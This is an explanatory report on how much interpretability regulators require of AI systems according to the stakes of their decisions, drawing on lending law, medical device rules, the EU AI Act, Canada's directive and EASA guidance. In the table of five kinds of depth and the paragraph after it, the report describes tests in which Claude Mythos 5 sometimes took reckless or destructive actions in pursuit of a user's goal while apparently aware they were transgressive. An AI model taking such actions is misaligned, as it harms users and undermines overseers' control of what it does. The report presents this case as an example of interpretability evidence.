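# How Much Interpretability to Require of an AI System, Given the Stakes of Its Decisions

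## What an interpretability requirement asks for

An interpretability requirement obliges the people who build or use an AI system to make its workings or outputs understandable to someone else. Such requirements appear in lending law, medical device regulation, the European Union's AI Act and the safety policies of AI companies, and they differ greatly in what they ask people to produce. A lender may have to give an applicant a sentence or two about one decision, while the developer of a large language model may publish a long report of test results that doesn't explain how the model works.

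### A refused loan, a medical alert and a model release

If a US bank's scoring model turns down a credit applicant, the bank owes the applicant a written statement of reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022), those reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The bank may not simply reply that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons. The explanation is a short list of the factors behind one decision, addressed to the applicant.

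A nurse who sees a hospital alert has to decide how urgently to examine the patient, and for that the false alarm rate matters at least as much as a list of factors that may have contributed to the alert. On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared software from Bayesian Health that monitors patient records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company's summary, available in Innolitics' *K250680 · Bayesian Health, Inc* (2026), describes a machine-learning algorithm with 115 inputs and a single output, a flag that reads "Sepsis Risk High". Clinicians can open a summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to the flag. They also have results from a study of 7,732 hospital encounters, in which 11.7% of flags were correct, meaning that they fell within the 24 hours surrounding the onset of sepsis.

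For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, there may be no single output to explain. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it gave its reasons in a system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous model's safeguards. It also cited outside testing by the evaluation group METR, whose findings agreed with its view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. These reasons cover what the model can do, across every use people might make of it, and why the company thought release acceptable, but not how the model computes an answer.

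The three explanations are not interchangeable. A loan applicant could not learn from an error rate what to correct, and a government could not learn from a list of factors behind one answer whether Fable 5.1 can help make a weapon.

### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is a statement given to a particular person about why a system produced an output or how it generally behaves. A model may come with a fluent explanation even if nobody can understand how it produces its outputs.

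Official bodies use these terms less consistently than these definitions suggest. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities. It uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how, and notes that NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the two. In NIST's *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), interpretability depends on whether the output "can be used to make a meaningful decision". ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, acknowledge the inconsistency in their technical specification on the subject (2025) and use "explainability" as the umbrella term.

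Under NIST's draft wording, a sepsis flag with a good user guide could count as interpretable even if no one could follow the algorithm behind it. To judge whether a system complies with a rule that uses the word "interpretable", a reader first has to know which meaning the drafters intended.

An opaque model is one whose computation people cannot follow even when they have full access to it. The popular term "black box" is used for both opaque models and secret ones. The draft ISO/IEC specification distinguishes an opaque box, which lacks any intelligible structure, from a closed box, whose outputs are all that outsiders can obtain. A vendor's secret scorecard is closed but may be simple. A large language model that anyone can download is open but still opaque, because people usually cannot understand its millions of parameters even when they have access to them. A disclosure rule can therefore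 make a model open without making it intelligible.

Opacity also comes in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent", and that the acceptable extent depends on the context and on who is asking.

### Who needs an explanation

Five audiences recur in laws and standards, and each has a different use for what it receives.

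- **The person affected**, such as the loan applicant or the patient, needs grounds for contesting a decision or for doing something about it.
- **The user**, such as the nurse or a loan officer, has to decide how far to rely on an output. For some clinical software US law makes this the test. One criterion in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is that the software should let a clinician "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it.
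- **The provider**, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market, needs to find faults and fix them.
- **The auditor** needs evidence with which to test the provider's claims.
- **The regulator** needs to know whether the system complies with the law and whom to hold responsible if it does not.

The deployer is the hospital or bank that uses a system. It often has to get an explanation from a provider and pass it on to patients or applicants.

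Developers mostly need a global explanation of how the model behaves in general, whereas end users need a local explanation of a single output. Ward draws this distinction in *Interpretability requirements*, University of York guidance on safety-critical systems, and also distinguishes explanations by when they are needed. After an accident, an investigator wants to know why that one event happened. Where an accident would be intolerable, the priority is to predict the model's behaviour beforehand.

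One document rarely serves all of these readers. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to that of a neuroscience professor, who would describe the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and a friend. Adding detail can make an explanation more accurate but less useful to its reader. Yet most existing requirements in finance do not differentiate between audiences, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

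### Five kinds of depth

The depth of a requirement is the kind of understanding that it demands. It helps to distinguish five.

| Kind | What it is | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A written account of a system's purpose, data, performance and limits | What is this system for, and where should no one use it? | The sepsis software's summary lists groups in whom the company has not validated it, among them children and maternity patients |
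| Behavioural evidence | Measurements of what a system does across many test cases, made without looking inside it | How often does it go wrong, and for whom? | 11.7% of sepsis flags were correct |
| Decision reasons | The factors said to have produced one particular output | Why this result? | "Your debts are too high for your income" |
| Readable model | A model simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation | How does it reach any result? | Two points for no missed payments, one for a year in the same job, one for low debts; approve at three |
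| Internal evidence | Findings about what an opaque model computes, drawn from its internal activity | What is going on inside during this behaviour? | Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5 during destructive actions |

The last example comes from tests in which Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. A count of destructive actions could not have supported that statement, because the model might behave the same way whether or not it registered the transgression.

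This classification is meant to help compare rules that use different terms, and it has no legal standing. One alternative, from ISO/IEC, groups the technical approaches into empirical analysis, post hoc interpretation, inherently interpretable components, and designs in which the architecture or the task makes explanation easier.

A deeper kind of interpretability does not always include the shallower ones among the five. A readable model does supply decision reasons, since anyone can read the reasons for a refusal from the scorecard in the table, but only behavioural evidence can show how many approved applicants later default. The finding about Mythos 5 does not show how often destructive actions occur, and it would not help a person understand why the model gave them a particular answer. A rule-maker who demands only the deepest kind may therefore miss a simpler kind that would be more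 useful.

A model's readability also depends on its size. *Task 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, classes decision trees as broadly interpretable but warns that a tree with thousands of features and relationships is much harder to follow. People reason with only a few variables at a time, so a rule that approves models by type alone can allow one that no person could work through.

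### How people explain an opaque model

Most explanations of opaque models are post-hoc, meaning a second method produces them after the model has given its output. Many of these methods probe the model from outside by changing its inputs and recording what happens to the output.

Feature attribution, the most common form, gives each input factor a share of the output. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from international insurance supervisors, an insurer tells a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on a premium, vehicle type for 30% and location for 20%. The two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, produce such results in different ways. LIME makes small changes to one case, reruns the model on the altered versions and fits a much simpler model to the results.

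A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. For example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have approved the loan at £45,000. This explanation is easier to act on than a list of percentages, but it leaves out how much the other factors each counted.

Either kind of statement can be wrong about the model. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computed. The ICO cautions that post-hoc tools often only imperfectly approximate the original system. A language model's own account of its reasons needs the same caution, because that account is another output and the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

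Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to identify the concepts and computations inside a neural network. The network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The researchers record these numbers, the network's internal activity, over many inputs and look for patterns that recur when a certain concept is present, such as when a text involves deception.

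Such a pattern may accompany the concept without affecting the answer, so researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening it while the network is running and checking whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. If it does, they have evidence that the pattern plays a part in the behaviour, at least on the inputs they tried, but they do not yet have an account of everything else that the network computes.

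### Requiring an explanation and verifying it

A rule can require an explanation without ensuring that it is accurate. Phillips and colleagues treat the existence of an explanation, its intelligibility to the recipient and its accuracy as separate principles. A system satisfies the first by giving any evidence or reasons, even incorrect ones. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a model may refuse a loan to an applicant who would have failed to repay it, and the bank may still give the wrong reason for the refusal.

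The ISO/IEC draft has useful terms for this gap. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it played any part. If a model refuses an applicant mainly because of their postcode, and the applicant also has heavy debts, the debts would justify the refusal but would be a false account of why the model made it. US lending law requires the rationale. The CFPB (2023) stated in a later circular that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors" considered. To enforce this, someone has to examine the model as well as the letter.

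When the FDA (2024) created the medical device category that includes the sepsis flag, it required clinical performance tests, tests of how outputs respond to disturbed or missing inputs, evidence that users interpret the results correctly, and labelling that explains how to read them. It did not require a test of whether the factors on the screen match what the algorithm computed, so a manufacturer can meet every requirement with a list of factors that is plausible but wrong.

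For frontier models, outsiders start from what the developer chooses to publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reviews the transparency and verifiability of the documents rather than the models themselves. A reader can see from a system card whether the company reported a test, but needs access to the model and the test materials to repeat it.

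The recipient's impression of an explanation is a poor substitute for such checks. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which domain experts based their trust on how well an explanation matched what they already believed. A physician may therefore accept a list of sepsis factors because they are medically sound, but that is not evidence that the algorithm used them. The paper also notes that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation, and that most do not specify how to evaluate one.

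### Depth and stakes

The stakes of a system are the harm that a wrong output can do. They depend on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects, and how much the decision depends on the output. Many policymakers think that higher stakes should require more explanation. Ramachandram and colleagues find that regulatory frameworks converge on stricter interpretability standards for higher-risk uses. In banking, the Bank for International Settlements paper proposes that the required explainability be proportionate to how critical the use is and how complex the model is, according to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss banking-law centre.

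The three cases do not fit that pattern neatly. The loan applicant has a right to accurate reasons for a single decision. The sepsis flag can affect whether a patient lives, and the FDA's controls for it rest mainly on measured performance. Fable 5.1 could affect far more people than either, and Anthropic defended its release largely with tests of behaviour and capability. Some of this variation may be sensible. The ICO observes that standards of justification in lending favour fully transparent models, while safety standards in medicine lead to extensive performance testing. On that view, higher stakes might call for more of the evidence that suits the field, rather than a deeper kind of evidence.

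Anyone who writes an interpretability requirement therefore has to decide whether higher stakes should require deeper interpretability, and whether anyone can check that a system has reached the required depth. The answers depend on each other. If no one can yet verify evidence about a frontier model's internals well enough to rely on it, a rule that requires such evidence before release will either block every release or let companies release models based on claims the regulator cannot test.

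## Grading the stakes of a deployment

Regulators usually grade the use of an AI system rather than the model inside it, because the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. The EU AI Act relies on a list of sensitive uses. Medical and banking regulators base the grade on both how much harm a wrong decision would do and how much the decision depends on the model's output. Canada's federal government adds up points from a questionnaire. The grade mainly determines how much testing and oversight a system needs. Canada's directive on automated decisions and the guidance of EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, also specify what explanation people should get at different levels.

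### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by category rather than by a calculated score. The first category is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law already requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for many medical devices. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which range from hiring and school admissions to policing and border control. The entries in Annex III can be narrow. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) deal separately with public benefits, the creditworthiness of individuals, and pricing for life and health insurance, all under access to essential services. AI used to price car insurance therefore falls outside the insurance entry.

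Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
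- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, reliability or finances. The provider applies the test to its own product and must document its reasoning before putting the product on the market.

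The list in Annex III gives developers an early and fairly certain answer, but it doesn't distinguish between levels of high risk. Software that watches for cheating in exams is in the same category as software that ranks emergency patients. Lists also go out of date, and the European Commission has to consider every year whether to revise this one. It does so in its *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1*.

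### Severity and influence

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a grid that categorizes medical software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and how directly the software's output affects care. Software in Category IV has the greatest potential impact.

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output informs care |
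|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Sepsis is a critical condition, and a flag that sends a nurse to a patient's bedside drives the next step in care without making a diagnosis. Software that raises such flags would probably fall into Category III.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers used a similar pair of factors in V&V 40, its 2018 standard for judging computer models of medical devices. "Model influence" is the weight a model carries relative to the other evidence, and "decision consequence" is the harm a wrong decision could cause. The FDA adopted both terms in January 2025 draft guidance on AI that drug companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

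In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and the company wants a model to identify low-risk patients, who could go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. A mistake could kill someone, and the model alone determines who goes home, so the model risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether vials of an injected drug hold the right volume. An error would again be serious, but the company also measures a sample of vials before releasing a batch, so the model has less influence and its risk is lower. The risk grade determines how much evidence the company should provide that the model is credible for that use.

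US bank regulators also combine two factors, but leave it to each bank to turn them into tiers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with the two other federal banking agencies, bases a model's materiality on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. As for purpose, models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. The model's complexity is considered separately, as part of its "inherent risk", along with the quality of its data and the assumptions behind it.

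The agencies that issued SR 26-2 stated that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving banks to choose their own controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI. With the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

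### Canada's impact score

Canada's directive applies to federal departments that use software to make or support a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department first completes a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation and audit trails. A department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points.

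The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* record a score of 30 points and Level I for a machine-learning tool that helps manage workload.

The score bands in the table below come from the current questionnaire. The other columns follow the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of the directive's 2025 amendment.

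| Level | Score | Likely effect of the decision | Explanation | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | A published account of how the system works in general | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | The published account, plus individual reasons after a refusal or a regulatory action | The system may decide alone |
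| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing | The same as at Level II | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | The same as at Level II | A person |

The published account must describe in plain language the system's role, its input data and where they come from, the criteria it applies, its output, the main factors behind a decision, and the results of any reviews or audits. The individual explanation must give the reason for the decision and the main factors that led to the system's output, for which the draft suggests "a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights". It must also tell the client how officers used that output.

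Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duty to explain decisions already changed between Level I and Level II. According to an assessment form the Government of Canada produced under that version, each individual explanation also had to cover the training data. Under the 2024 draft, only the published account would have to cover the data, and individual explanations would also have to describe the part officers played.

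Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems from before 24 June 2025 into line with the amended directive, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The section numbers in the current questionnaire's instructions differ from those in the draft, so the Treasury Board evidently changed the text before adopting it. Departments should take the exact wording of their duties from the version in force.

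The duty to explain therefore increases only once, between Level I (little impact) and Level II (moderate impact). Level I requires documentation, and the higher levels also require reasons for decisions. From Level III, a person must make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs review by at least two outside experts and approval from the Treasury Board. Even for irreversible decisions, the directive does not require a readable model or internal evidence.

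It is also unclear how good an explanation has to be. A witness who had worked on the directive told Canada's Parliament that departments asked what standard they had to meet and that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists explanation among the directive's challenges. The suggested "scoring or weights" would suit a points scorecard, but a language model has no short list of weights that an official could copy into a letter. A department using a language model would probably have to rely on a post-hoc explanation.

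### EASA's levels of authority

EASA grades an AI system mainly by how much authority it has relative to the crew or controllers. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, an early account of the scheme, Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems collaborate with them, and Level 3 covers more autonomous (3A) or fully autonomous (3B) systems. EASA's 2024 concept paper divides the lower levels further. A Level 1A system helps a person take in information, for example by highlighting other aircraft on a display, while a Level 1B system helps the person decide what to do. A Level 2 system can make and carry out some decisions itself, under human direction or as part of a shared task.

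The concept paper sets explainability objectives for two groups. One is engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. The applicant has to identify who in this group needs an explanation and why, choose methods that provide it, and make sure the system records enough data for an investigation.

The other group is end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. The objectives for them begin at Level 1B, where the system starts to affect decisions. An explanation has to be clear and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. The applicant must ensure that the explanation is valid and decide how much detail to give and when, since a pilot seconds from landing can't read a paragraph. Users should be able to ask for more detail.

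EASA wrote in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It is now turning its guidance into regulation, starting with a notice of proposed amendment that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal still classifies systems by their authority but adds the level of safety impact as a criterion. A second proposal will link these general specifications to existing aviation rules.

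Canada's directive and EASA's guidance differ on who should get an explanation. A Canadian department must explain a decision to the person it affects, whether or not an officer was involved. Under EASA's objectives, explanations go to the people who operate or certify the system, and passengers get none. The 2024 concept paper covers only Levels 1 and 2, and its objectives for end users could not simply carry over to Level 3B, the top of the scale, because a fully autonomous system has no pilot who could act on an explanation in time. Assurance would have to come from evidence that engineers gather before the flight and records that investigators read afterwards.

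### One model in three jobs

Suppose three organisations license the same language model. One uses it to draft emails, a lender uses it to score personal loan applications, and a hospital uses it to rank patients waiting in its emergency department. At each, a staff member approves every output.

| Scheme | Drafting emails | Scoring personal loans | Ranking emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not listed | High-risk, Annex III point 5(b) | High-risk, Annex III point 5(d), and possibly also as a medical device |
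| IMDRF grid | Does not apply | Does not apply | Category III, or II if the output only informs care |
| FDA draft on drug decisions | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| SR 26-2 | Excluded as generative AI | Excluded as generative AI | Does not apply |
| Canada's directive, if a federal body runs the system | Does not apply | Probably Level II or III | Probably Level III or IV |
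| EASA's levels, by analogy | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |

The sharpest disagreement is over the loans. In the EU, the lender's system is high-risk and cannot use the exemption, because scoring a person's finances is profiling. In the United States, the SR 26-2 guidance would cover an ordinary statistical model that did the same job, but not the language model the lender has switched to. The applicant's right to reasons comes from other law and does not depend on the type of model.

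Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 measures risk to the bank rather than harm to the applicant. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and exposure depends on the bank's business. A small loan programme may be immaterial to a large bank even though each refusal matters greatly to the applicant. A rule meant to protect applicants should therefore not use the bank's own materiality grade.

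Canada's scheme can place the loan system only one level below the hospital's system for emergency patients. If the loan system receives half of the available points in every area of the questionnaire, it scores 50% without a deduction, at the top of Level II. If the hospital's system receives the maximum for impact and type of decision, and half of the points everywhere else, it scores 68%, which is in Level III. Impact and type of decision account for only 60 of the 169 points, so even a system with the gravest possible consequences needs many points for its data, design or project to reach Level IV.

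EASA's levels group all three uses together because in each case the model assists a person who has the final say. The proposed safety-impact criterion would separate the hospital's system from the other two. A scale based on authority alone can show who needs an explanation to supervise the system, but not how much harm a mistake would do.

### How grading fails

All of these schemes depend on knowing what people will use the system for. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know, and a deployer's intended use may change. An employee given the model to draft emails may start asking it to summarise loan applicants' files. In a Canadian department, this new use alone would bring the tool under the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes drafting documents but includes summaries that help officers determine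 a client's eligibility. Departments must review their assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. These reviews work only if someone notices the new use, which can begin without any change to the software. For the most capable models, some policymakers have therefore proposed thresholds based on computing power or capabilities, which do not depend on a known use.

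Small decisions can also add up to a large harm. If forty lenders use one model to screen applicants for small loans, each may reasonably consider the model immaterial, but an applicant whom the model wrongly marks down will be refused by all forty. The agencies behind SR 26-2 recommend that a bank assess the aggregate risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. This catches a shared fault within one bank, but no single bank can see the effect across all forty lenders. Canada's questionnaire grades a whole system rather than a single decision, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients. But a federal department can't see how other organisations use the same model either.

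Several schemes give a lower grade to software that only advises. The EU exemption depends on whether the output materially influences a decision, the IMDRF grid puts software that informs care in a lower category, and EASA puts assistance at Level 1. But people may follow advice almost every time. *When is a decision automated* describes a tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers scrutinized an application more or less depending on its rating, so the tool affected their work before they had looked at the case.

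In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a German credit agency was making automated decisions when it supplied scores but left the decision to the lender. A low score usually led to a refusal. In 2023 the court held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Canada's directive avoids this question by covering any score, recommendation or summary that an officer sees while deciding, even if the officer makes the final decision.

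The presence of a human reviewer is thus weak evidence that an output is only advisory. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a report by the EU's data protection supervisor that identified common flawed assumptions about such oversight. A deployer can test whether an output is only advisory by recording how often staff override it, and Canada's 2024 draft would require departments to document these overrides. A low override rate does not prove that staff defer to the system, because the output may usually be right. A more informative test is to count how many errors staff catch, either in cases where the output was wrong or in a trial with known errors inserted.

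Finally, a threshold gives people a reason to get a rating just below it. Sometimes they do this by improving the system, as when the drug company measures a sample of its vials, which lowers the model's influence and makes patients safer. In other cases they change only the description. A manufacturer could call its triage software background information for nurses and claim Category II instead of III, even though the nurses use it exactly as before.

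Canada's scoring rules also allow this. A system with 140 risk points scores 83%, which is Level IV. If the department earns enough safeguard points, the deduction leaves 119 points, or 70%, and the system drops to Level III. It then no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval, although a wrong decision would do as much harm to the client as before. Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option on the questionnaire when they do not know an answer, so a department that has learned little about a vendor's model may get a lower level than one that investigated it thoroughly. However, departments must publish the completed assessment on a government website, where outsiders can compare the answers with what they know of the system.

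## Deciding whether higher stakes call for deeper explanation

After grading a system's stakes, a regulator must decide what a higher grade should change. Most of the schemes above add testing or oversight rather than deeper explanation. Some researchers think the highest-stakes decisions should be based on models that people can understand. Others think an explanation adds little to a model that has performed well in trials. They disagree partly because they dispute facts, such as how much using a model people can understand reduces accuracy, and partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

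### Readable models and accuracy

Rudin (2018) made the best-known argument for deeper explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that organisations should use readable models for such decisions, rather than opaque models with post-hoc explanations, for two main reasons. First, a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Second, a readable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one. If both are true, an organisation that chooses an opaque model risks misleading people and gains almost nothing.

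An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its reader can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions may give the wrong reasons for them. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, and both correlate with race. A second model, built to explain the first, could therefore imitate its predictions by using race. The resulting explanation could be that the first model predicted an arrest because the person was black, even if the first model never used race.

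Rudin's main evidence on accuracy is a comparison with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

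It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar accuracy and similar rates of both kinds of error.

A short model also gives its users fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge who can read the model will also notice that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores this too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that it does.

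The COMPAS example is weaker evidence against opaque models than it first appears. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could probably understand it if the company published it, so in the terms used earlier, it is closed rather than opaque. The comparison shows that a court can do without a secret and complicated tool, but it doesn't show that a readable model can match a neural network.

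FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence on that point. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, found no difference in performance, and won a prize. In earlier work on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms Rudin compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

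The method behind the three-rule model puts an explicit price on readability. The algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

training error + λ × size

where training error is the share of past cases the model gets wrong and size is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Rudin also offers a reason why accurate short models might be common. A limited dataset usually allows many different models that predict almost equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture, and it gives no guarantee for any particular task.

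All of this evidence comes from data in which each input means something by itself, such as a number of earlier offences, whereas a single pixel in an X-ray does not. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. One such network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, but only the last step is readable, since ordinary opaque layers still determine what counts as a resemblance. Language is harder still, because Rudin's examples all predict or classify, while a language model can produce any text, and nobody has built a readable model that can do the same.

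Rudin proposed two possible rules. The stronger would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule suits a regulator who doesn't know how much accuracy would be lost by requiring a readable model, because the provider has to find out. Neither rule would do much about general-purpose chatbots, because there is no readable alternative to compare them with.

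### Validation instead of explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that where people understand causes poorly, they should trust careful measurement over explanation. London drew on examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and lithium had by then been used as a mood stabiliser for about half a century, still without a settled explanation. Other treatments had a convincing explanation and failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. On this view, high stakes call for better trials, and a blanket preference for simpler models can lead to avoidable deaths.

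Requiring explanations could lead to more errors. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and explains nothing, and a physician who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate over the tool. Among 1,000 patients, however, the tool would make 20 errors and the physician 150. Patients would be better off with the physician only if the explanations helped someone catch more than 130 of those 150 errors.

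In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion from Rudin's first premise, that post-hoc explanations may not give a model's real reasons. They warn that such explanations leave doctors with "ersatz understanding". They don't object to readable models that perform as well as opaque ones, but they expect readable models to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences. They therefore want regulators to require well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, rather than explanations. They disagree with Rudin mostly about whether an accurate readable model is available, which a developer can settle for a given task by building and testing both kinds.

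A trial can miss the danger of acting on an accurate prediction. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the ranking to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Caruana's team chose a less accurate model in which they could see and correct how asthma affected the predictions. London replied that the network accurately predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had tested it for.

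Both points are sound, but they don't have equal force in practice. A test on past records would have given the network a high score. A trial of the actual decision could have exposed the danger, but only after some patients had been sent home. A readable model exposed it before deployment. The case for validation also depends on trials being run, and Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market by a route that does not usually require a clinical trial.

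How much the software acts on its own also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, concludes that there is a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

### Costs and benefits

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes deciding case by case how much explanation an AI system needs. An organisation would first consider who receives the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether users or certifiers need an explanation to do their work. It would then see which technical methods are available and choose the explanation whose benefits most exceed its costs.

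They list seven costs: design work, lost accuracy, storage of decision logs, exposure of trade secrets, conflict with security or privacy, less freedom to decide differently in future, and slower innovation. Several of these apply to detecting money laundering. They cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of global GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of that money. Banks give explainability as one reason they have not adopted better detection models. Publishing how a detector works would also help criminals evade it.

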